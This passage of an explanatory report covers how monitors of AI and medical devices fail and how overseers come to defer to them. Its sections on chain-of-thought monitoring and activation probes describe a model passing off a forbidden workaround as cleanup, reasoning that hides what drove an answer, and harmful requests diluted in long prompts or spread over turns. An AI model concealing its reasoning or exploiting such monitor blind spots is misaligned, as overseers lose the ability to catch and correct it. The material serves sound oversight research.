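Newer classifiers can make a similar mistake with writing systems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, warns that a classifier can learn to give text a higher "unsafe" score just because it is in a non-Latin script. That could happen if most of the non-Latin examples in the training data were harmful. HaloGuard's developers built their multilingual data to remove this shortcut. Machine translation can also introduce wrong labels, because a translated example keeps its English original's label. An English insult can become a harmless phrase in another language and still be labeled unsafe.

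Labels also affect the measured miss rate. On an English benchmark, a small version of HaloGuard missed 9.5% of unsafe items according to the original labels, but 3.1% on a version of the benchmark that HaloGuard's developers call "de-noised". If the developers are right about the noise, the original labels accounted for about two thirds of the apparent misses. However, developers have an interest in finding such errors, and fewer people are available to look for them in Igbo than in English. HaloGuard's main multilingual test covers 17 languages but uses translated English data, so it may not show how the model handles abuse originally written in those languages.

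### Why written reasoning is easier to monitor on some tasks

Some monitors fail because the input contains little evidence of the problem. A model's written reasoning gives a chain-of-thought monitor more evidence on some tasks than on others.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most designs spend a fixed amount of computation on each. For an easy question, that may be enough to settle the answer before the model writes any reasoning, and the text may then be a justification for that answer. For a hard question, the model has to work in stages, using the text to store intermediate results and read them back later, so a monitor that reads the text sees part of the actual work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction between tasks that require written reasoning and tasks that don't in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

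*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both, but the benchmarks were challenging, and good results would be expected on that kind of task.

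*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), from OpenAI, introduced a broader set of tests. The company used them again for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. Others ask whether the model used a particular step, such as a theorem, or whether its output has a particular property, such as a cheat in a piece of code. The score combines both error rates:

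score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Scores generally rose with the length of the written reasoning. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the fall to shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. When testers compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap between the models closed at the longer lengths. OpenAI also writes that Astra seems to have less need to write out its reasoning. If so, a more capable model can do more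 tasks without writing anything useful to a monitor, and the monitor will work poorly on more tasks even if nobody changes it.

Length doesn't fully explain Astra's lower scores. Even when it wrote at length, it scored lower than its predecessor on tests of destructive actions and on health questions where the added influence was a patient's opinion. The influence changed its answers, but Astra gave what looked like independent reasons for them. In some coding tests, it described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup.

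OpenAI made these measurements itself, and some rest on very few cases. It left out results with fewer than three real instances of the behavior, but a miss rate based on three cases can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The general link with length is better supported, because it appeared in both the 2025 paper and the later tests.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which process text through the same layers several times and so allow more computation before the model writes a token. Several safety experts told the magazine that this had not necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, but they worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow the models' reasoning at all.

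Even when a model needs written reasoning, the text can leave out something that affected the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with hard prediction tasks. In one, models chose among ten thyroid diagnoses from a patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. They then removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the same case many times.

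Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it. The minimum fraction of correct answers that depended on the detail is

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on knowing the sex. A good monitor should detect that influence in at least a fifth of the reasoning texts behind correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, this minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labeled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone. The texts almost never acknowledged either influence.

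A patient's sex may be a good reason for a diagnosis, but the model's written reasoning gives no sign that it played a part, so a monitor would also miss a case in which sex affected the diagnosis and shouldn't have. Bürger and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between needing written reasoning to reach the answer and needing it to deal with one particular detail. For example, a model might have to write out unit conversions but be able to take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. In the thyroid cases, however, their test suggests that most of the detail's influence entered during the written reasoning without showing in the text. When they added the detail only at the moment the model settled on an answer, it had only 7% to 14% of its usual effect. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when a model must spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor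 is looking for. They tested harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the size of the problem in the largest models is unknown.

Hard tasks are harder to monitor because the monitor must also understand the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines whether monitors can recognize a faulty argument on a hard technical problem when the conclusion looks acceptable. A monitor that can only check the conclusion would pass all such arguments, even if every faulty step were visible.

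### Probes that lose a short request in a long input

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. Running it takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. They made the harmful long prompts by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of ordinary computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

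The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose each token of a 200-token harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is +2, well above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. The measured results were about as bad as in this invented example.

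| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as monitor | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
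| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still had the same problem. It raised no false alarms on long prompts, so by that measure alone it would have looked like the best monitor in the table for them. The overall error score also hid the failure. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, because real attacks are rare, and the attention probe scored 3.5% on that measure, against 2.0% for the best monitor they tested.

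The two successful attention-based repairs show that the activations already contained the evidence. Training on long prompts worked but cost 22 times as much. The rolling-window probe averages the scores of ten neighboring tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute it. A cruder method used the highest-scoring individual tokens. It missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts, because a few of their hundreds of thousands of tokens are likely to score high by chance.

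Attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation were also hard to detect. The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of them, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, even though its training data included such conversations.

### Findings left out under a narrow instruction

A model can also recognize a problem and leave it out of its report because the instruction asked about something else. Shin (2026) tested this in a preprint, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, using 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung and pressing on it. Shin asked the models either for all significant findings or for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

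With the open request, the models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every case. With the narrow request, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The description was the same both times, so an inability to recognize the finding can't explain the difference. The models completed the requested nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a test that scored only the nodule report would have given them high marks.

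One could object that the models did as they were told. Shin replies that people miss things in the same way when a task narrows their attention, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for nodules overlooked a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. The objection is convincing for another of Shin's conditions, in which the models were told not to mention anything else and all four left out every dangerous finding. But a request for a detailed nodule work-up does not rule out mentioning other findings. The reason for an omission makes little difference to the physician, because a report that mentions only the nodule looks the same whether or not the model recognized something worse.

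More recent or larger models did not always do better. In a smaller test with 24 descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9% of cases under either the narrow request or the outright ban, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. GPT-5 never reported it in its valid answers, but only nine pairs of answers to the narrow and open requests were usable. Report length also seemed to matter. Answers to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers were longer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding in 88% of cases.

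The descriptions came from templates, and the two language models that judged the answers, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. When Shin rescored Claude Haiku 4.5's answers with GPT-4o mini as the only judge, the main results for that model did not change. In a trial with real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when asked to count ribs. However, the judges disagreed too often about such findings for Shin to measure the effect reliably.

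## How people come to defer to a reassuring reading

An overseer can follow a monitor by acting when it raises an alarm, or by doing nothing when it raises none. Joachim Meyer, who studied warning systems, called the first compliance and the second reliance. He drew the distinction in a 2001 article and developed it in another in 2004. Reliance in this narrow sense is often sensible. A nurse who lets a patient sleep because the oximeter shows 97% is usually right to rely on it, but her reliance becomes over-reliance when the reading is wrong.

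People can rely on a monitor's silence without acting on its alarms, or the reverse. A nurse on a noisy ward may ignore half the alarms and still never look at a patient whose monitor is quiet. Another may answer every alarm and also check the quiet patients.

Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that an automated aid's false alarms and misses affect people differently. People in their experiments flew a simulated drone and searched for targets while an aid watched for system failures. When the aid missed failures, they watched the gauges more closely, which left less attention for their other tasks. When it raised false alarms, they became slower to respond to its alerts. In a 2007 experiment, however, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms also made people less willing to relax while the aid was quiet.

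The drone operators could see when the aid missed a failure because the gauges showed it, but a nurse usually can't see what a monitor misses. She discovers a false alarm as soon as she checks the patient, but she may never learn of a miss. The EXAKT oximeters raised fewer false alarms for patients with darker skin, so a nurse who judged them by their false alarms would have more reason to trust them for these patients, even though they missed these patients' problems more often.

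### Attention goes where the monitor is not

In their review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed people's failure to check a quiet monitor more to limited attention than to laziness. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once. The tasks people do by hand compete for attention with the one the machine does. Looking away from a machine that nearly always works lets people do their other tasks better, so they check it less and less.

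An experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993 supports this account. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They detected far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they detected nearly all the failures.

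Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. People can also look straight at evidence of a problem and miss it, partly because they aren't paying attention to it. Someone who expects a normal result may look at a gauge or scan without thinking about what it shows.

A monitor whose error differs by group seems to its overseer to have constant reliability. If nine patients in ten come from the group it serves well, it works well for long stretches, and the tenth patient's reading seldom gives the overseer a reason to change habits.

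### Why people don't learn where a monitor is weak

An overseer could trust a monitor for some cases and distrust it for others. Keller and Rice (2010) tested whether people distinguish in this way between two automated aids of different quality. Participants tracked a moving target while each aid monitored its own gauges. Participants' trust in one aid carried over to the other, and they treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one. Keller and Rice called this system-wide trust.

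In their experiment, the bad aid lowered people's trust in the good one. For the harm described here to occur, a device's good performance for the larger group of patients would have to raise trust in its readings for the smaller group. The experiment doesn't directly show that trust can rise this way, or that it spreads between groups of patients who share a device. But people who judge two visibly separate aids together are unlikely to keep a separate estimate of one device's reliability for each group.

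Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line. For each object, they could accept the system's recommendation or do the work themselves, and they then saw the outcome. They did better when the boundary depended on fewer features and when the system erred consistently on the same kinds of object.

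A nurse can see a patient's skin tone, but it is an imprecise guide to when an oximeter will be wrong. Oximeters give acceptable readings for most patients with dark skin, and they miss some low oxygen levels in patients with light skin. An AI system's errors may depend on a combination of language, subject and length that no user would think to track. The assembly-line workers also had a large advantage over hospital staff because they found out each time whether they had been right.

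An overseer can learn little without that feedback. Suppose she handles 1,000 cases, 100 of them from a smaller group, and 5% of the cases in each group are real problems. The smaller group then has five problems. If the monitor's miss rate is 27%, roughly the figure for darker skin in the earlier example of an oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high, it misses about 1.4 of the five on average (5 × 0.27 = 1.35).

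She won't learn about most of those misses. If a later blood test or a sudden decline reveals one miss in five, she will discover 0.27 misses on average and has a 76% chance of discovering none. The larger group has 45 real problems. At the 11.5% miss rate for lighter skin in the same example, the monitor misses about five of them, and she discovers about one. If anything, she would conclude from her experience that the monitor is weaker for the larger group.

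Even with careful records, she would need a long time to detect the difference. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 11.5% from 27% with a standard statistical test, she would need about 70 real problems from the smaller group. At five problems per 1,000 cases, someone would have to check about 14,000 cases against the reference standard.

Deferring can even look right when the overseer knows the monitor's average performance. Suppose its false alarm rate is 10% in both groups.

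| | "Fine" readings | Wrong "fine" readings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 775 | 5.2 | 0.67% |
| Smaller group | 87 | 1.35 | 1.55% |
| Both together | 862 | 6.5 | 0.76% |

If missing a problem is 100 times as bad as making a check, and a check always finds the problem, then checking is worthwhile whenever more than 1% of "fine" readings are wrong. The overseer should therefore check every "fine" reading in the smaller group and none in the larger. But an overseer who knows only the combined error rate of 0.76% will check none in either group. Her reasoning is sound given that figure, but she would check the smaller group if she knew its separate error rate.

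### Missing marks on mammograms

Breast screening provided some of the first medical evidence that experts can miss things when a monitor flags nothing. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The marks are meant as a second look, and the person reading the mammogram should examine the whole image whether or not the software has marked it.

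Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with marks made by software. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, about half of the total. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the marks. The readers who saw the marks detected fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

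Those readers had the same images as the others, but they seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. However, the two groups contained different people, who may have differed in skill. The software also failed much more often in the test than it would in ordinary screening, so the result can't show how many cancers it caused readers to miss in practice.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) avoided the first problem by reanalyzing an earlier trial in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without the software. For 44 of the readers, the software raised detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose these groups of readers and cancers after seeing the data,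 and six readers is a very small sample. Still, the result counts against the idea that skill always protects people from a monitor's misses. The most skilled readers' detection could fall further because they were the ones likely to find a difficult cancer on their own.

The software's average effect would not have shown this harm, because small gains on many easy cases can offset large losses on a few difficult ones.

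### Models that are wrong about certain patients

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians notice when a model is wrong about a particular kind of patient. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure (a sudden inability to get enough oxygen or remove carbon dioxide) and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had contributed.

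Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study in which clinicians assessed two patients without AI, to establish a baseline, and six others after seeing a model's estimates. Three of these estimates came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another was biased to say that overweight people had heart failure.

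About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were colored areas on the chest X-ray showing where the model had found its evidence. In an example from the standard model, published by Michigan Engineering, the color covers the part of the lung that matters for pneumonia. For the model biased against overweight patients, it covered body fat. A clinician who understood the picture had a good reason to reject the biased model's estimate.

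| AI input | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased models was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have made no difference. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, lead researcher Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

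Explanations of this kind may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI system's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a picture of what had influenced the system raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

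The 2023 experiment is good evidence that clinicians don't spot a group-specific error from a few cases. It is weaker evidence that they defer to reassuring readings, because a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 mainly produces false alarms. Three biased estimates also give a clinician little chance to notice a pattern, although a doctor on a real ward might wait weeks to see three such patients.

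### From diagnosis to treatment

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient mainly through the treatment that follows. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured the treatment decisions of another 259 clinicians, using 45 real hospital cases. Clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, and a patient might need all three treatments or none.

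Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. When they saw the model's predictions, this fell to 50%. They gave more unnecessary treatments and withheld more necessary ones, so both alarming and reassuring predictions misled them.

The fall is large, but clinicians were far from copying the model. About 11% of the predictions in this comparison were correct, so a clinician who always followed them would have been right about 11% of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose clinicians copy the model in a share w of decisions and otherwise decide as they would alone:

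0.62 × (1 − w) + 0.11 × w = 0.50

This gives w = 0.24, or roughly one decision in four. The clinicians probably didn't divide their decisions so neatly, but this figure is a better guide to deference than the 12-point fall alone.

Another group of clinicians in the same experiment saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to be wrong. They had first confirmed that they understood this to mean that the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. If they had followed that instruction perfectly, they would have treated patients as they did without AI. Instead, they more often withheld needed treatment, especially if they had never used AI in their clinical work. They were still more accurate overall than clinicians who saw the wrong predictions.

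This result matters for any monitor that gives no alert. Clinicians became less likely to treat even though the message contained no reassurance about the patient. They may have taken the lack of a positive prediction as a weak sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions for which the model did give an estimate. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice might also explain some of the change. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, withholding treatment may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

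### Training, experience and resistance to wrong advice

Learning about AI's weaknesses might make clinicians defer to it less. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a test of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. All the physicians could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. The researchers randomly selected half of the physicians to receive advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases.

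The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three cases with errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Training therefore didn't make the physicians immune to wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained group and can't show whether training helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from correct advice helping the first group.

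Other clinicians have resisted wrong advice fairly well. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. The researchers counted how often an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. This rate was about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that they cite from other medical specialties. Overall, the experts did better with AI.

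A rate of 7% doesn't mean that experts follow only 7% of wrong suggestions. It leaves out everyone who was already wrong and found the mistake confirmed. It also depends on how often the system errs. Rosbach and colleagues describe a second measure, the weight of advice, which covers smaller shifts:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. People in experiments tend to give advice a weight of about 0.3. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI gave it an average weight of about 0.54. In the pathology study, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

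Giving a monitor's advice a weight of 0.5 is reasonable if the advice is as good as the person's own judgment and independent of it. The same weight is too high for a group where the monitor is much worse. People who give the monitor moderate weight everywhere can therefore be harmed by relying on it too much where it is weak, even if they don't trust it blindly.

Experts with more experience or more confidence in their own judgment depended less on the AI, while those with more confidence in the AI-assisted answers depended on it more. A time limit on half of the images made experts rely on the AI more, and their errors were larger when they followed bad advice. It did not make them abandon correct answers more often. Earlier studies have produced mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance.

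The finding about experience seems to conflict with the mammography result, in which the most skilled readers lost the most, but the tasks differed. Each pathologist had already estimated the percentage alone before seeing the software's number. The mammogram readers had to search an image, and a missing mark could make them search less carefully. An expert may recognize that a number is wrong, but a missing mark gives them no suggestion to evaluate. Skill may therefore protect people better from wrong advice than from missing warnings, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

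### People who check an AI system's answers

Experiments on AI oversight have found a similar difficulty in correcting wrong answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI working together could outperform either alone. Their questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deceptive behavior by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and paid online workers answered the same questions.

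The researchers then looked at 122 questions on which the model was least confident, where an overseer's help should be most useful. Workers answered these questions either alone or after seeing the model's two most likely answers with short explanations.

| Model's main answer | Questions | Workers alone | Workers with suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
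| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The suggestions helped when the model's main answer was right, but the smaller gain when it was wrong could be due to chance. Workers adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they noticed some difference but still usually went along with the model when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The 61% is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because workers did no worse on average with suggestions than without them, and most would have been wrong anyway. A few could even answer correctly by adopting a suggestion when the main answer was wrong, since the second answer was sometimes correct. Workers who rejected the suggestions on these questions were right 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one, but people who know a subject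 are also more likely to reject bad suggestions about it.

On 15 questions, most unassisted workers were right, but most assisted workers were wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. Some of these questions were tedious puzzles that a careful person could solve alone, and workers seem to have used the suggestions as a shortcut. On another 18 questions, most assisted workers were right despite two wrong suggestions. Some of these involved deceptive assistants whose intentions the model had missed.

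Flags were more useful in the deception tests. In several conversations, workers who had judged a deceptive assistant harmless when working alone reconsidered and reached the right answer after the model flagged something suspicious. If the model had reported nothing suspicious, it would have given them no reason to look again.

The model's confidence was little help in deciding which answers to recheck. Across three sets of deception tests, its confidence was about as likely to be higher for a wrong answer as for a right one. One of these sets, SHADE-Arena, contains records of AI agents that sometimes pursue a harmful secret goal while doing ordinary office work. The model was wrong on about 40% of these records, yet its confidence stayed high. An overseer who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed many of its mistakes.

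A second form of assistance led to the wrong final answer on every deception item in the test. The model split each question into smaller ones, answered those on which its confidence was high, and sent the rest to workers for help. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get its user to click on a suspicious link. The model produced ten questions about topics such as weeds and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so workers saw confident answers that did not address the deception. The test had fewer than 30 deception items, the workers were not experts, and a newer model might do better.

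### When the overseer is a model

Companies increasingly use AI models to oversee other programs by reviewing their output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) examined whether such models defer too. They asked language models to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw, and gave them notes from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it.

Each pair of code samples consisted of a function with a known flaw and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. Liu and Gao wrote notes containing false assurances for some flawed functions, stating that the missing safety check was present on a particular line, and notes containing false alarms for some fixed functions, stating that the new check was missing. Each model could have refuted either kind of note by reading the code. The researchers compared each model's verdicts with those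 it gave when it saw true notes about the same operations.

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model detected 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, although the alarms were meant to mislead it. An alarm seems to have directed the model to the relevant line, where it found the check. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

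Some models call nearly everything flawed, which leaves little room for an alarm to push them further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

- assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes
- alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

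If every answer contains a verdict, deepseek-chat's assurance shift is +0.11 and its alarm shift is −0.12, which gives an asymmetry of +0.23. A model that had only become more or less willing to report flaws would score about zero. The researchers then wrote down their prediction and tested seven new models from four companies. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven models, and false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the seven.

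When the researchers explicitly asked deepseek-chat to verify each note, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. The model could usually tell that an assurance was false but often didn't check. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to disprove, because the model has to establish that no relevant check exists, whereas it can refute an alarm by finding one. It refuted every false note in only 36 of 57 flawed functions, compared with 48 of the matching fixed ones.

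An instruction in the main request telling models to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to work at first, but most of the gain disappeared on new code. A separate verification step worked better for one of two models.

Language models closely resemble human overseers here, but the cause may differ, since models have no shift to finish or other patients to visit. Liu and Gao suggest that an assurance gives a model a reason to move on to another part of the code, but they also consider that training may make models inclined to agree. The asymmetry also varied by model. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it in the first test, but on another set of code they lowered its detection of flaws from 89% to 78%. A company that had run only the first test would have concluded that this model was safe from false reassurance.

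## What deference does to intervention rates

Laboratory experiments show that people defer to monitors, but the harm depends on how often deference stops someone from intervening. A short formula relates deference to how often it prevents intervention.

Suppose every patient in a group has a real problem, such as low oxygen. Let m be the monitor's miss rate for that group, a the chance that the overseer acts after an alarm, and s the chance that she acts when the monitor is silent. The monitor raises an alarm for a share 1 − m of these patients and stays silent for the rest, so

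intervention rate = (1 − m) × a + m × s

The chance s is above zero because a nurse has other evidence. She may notice that a patient is breathless or confused, or a routine blood test may come back low. The more she relies on the reading, the less she looks for such signs, and the lower s becomes.

If a and s are the same for two groups with miss rates m₁ and m₂, their intervention rates differ by

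gap = (m₂ − m₁) × (a − s)

The term a − s is how much an alarm raises the overseer's chance of acting. If it is zero, the monitor's errors make no difference. The table uses miss rates of 11.5% and 27.4%, from the earlier example of an oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high on darker skin, and assumes that the nurse acts on 95% of alarms.

| Chance of acting when the monitor is silent | Intervention rate, lighter skin | Intervention rate, darker skin | Gap |
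|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 5.6 points |
| 10% | 85.2% | 71.7% | 13.5 points |

The device is the same in both rows, but the gap more than doubles when the nurse relies on it more. Patients with lighter skin also lose nearly 6 points.

A small gap in intervention rates doesn't prove that care is good. If false alarms have led staff to answer only half of all alarms, and they act on 10% of silent cases, the intervention rates for the two groups are 45.4% and 39.0%. The gap is only 6.4 points, but most patients in both groups go without help.

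The formula for the gap assumes that overseers treat both groups alike, but in a real hospital they may not, which could narrow or widen the gap. A nurse who knows about the oximeter's error might check patients with darker skin more often. To close the 13.5-point gap, she would have to act on 59% of the problems the oximeter misses in these patients, compared with 10% for everyone else. If staff instead answered only 85% of alarms for patients with darker skin, the gap would grow to 20.8 points, of which the device would account for 13.5. Hospital records show only the total gap, so researchers have to work out how much of it comes from the device.

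One patient may also face several decisions that depend on the same kind of reading. Thomas Valley, a critical care specialist who co-wrote an editorial on the EXAKT study, told HealthDay (2026) that after a falsely normal reading, paramedics might leave a patient at home, emergency doctors might not admit one, and intensive-care doctors might withhold steroids from one with COVID-19. If a patient needs the right decision twice and the two are independent, single-decision rates of 85.2% and 71.7% become 72.6% and 51.4%, a gap of 21.2 points. The gap would be smaller in practice because real decisions are not independent. An oximeter that reads too high on a patient once will probably do so again.

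### Less oxygen in intensive care

Oxygen treatment is a good place to look for these effects because staff use oximeter readings when they adjust the flow. In *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients*, Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) examined the records of 3,069 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital who received oxygen through a nasal cannula, a tube with two prongs that sit in the nostrils. The researchers calculated each patient's average flow, weighted by time, over a period of up to five days that ended early if the patient needed stronger breathing support. For example, six hours at 2 liters a minute and two hours at 4 average 2.5.

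At a given arterial saturation, oximeters read about 0.9 points higher in Black patients than in White patients, and about 0.6 points higher in Asian and Hispanic patients. Black and Asian patients received about 0.29 liters per minute less oxygen than White patients, and Hispanic patients received 0.24 liters per minute less.

The researchers then added the difference between each patient's average oximeter reading and average arterial saturation to their statistical model. Once they did, race and ethnicity no longer predicted the flow of oxygen. The formula implies this result if staff respond to readings in the same way for everyone and the readings differ by group.

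The result is not proof. The researchers compared averages over a stay, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Racial and ethnic discrepancies in pulse oximetry performance* points out that they did not match the oximeter and blood readings by time. The causation could also be partly reversed. A patient who receives less oxygen for some other reason will have a lower saturation, and oximeters overestimate more when saturation is low, so less treatment could itself widen the difference between the two readings. The groups were also small, with 207 Black, 112 Hispanic and 83 Asian patients. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Racial Disparities in Care Tied to Differences in Pulse Oximeter Performance* (2022) notes that the researchers had data on self-reported race, not skin tone.

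A lower oxygen flow does not always harm a patient, either. According to NEJM Journal Watch, oximeter readings averaged 97.6% for Black patients and 96.7% for White patients. Many of these patients probably had enough oxygen most of the time, and some may have needed less than they received.

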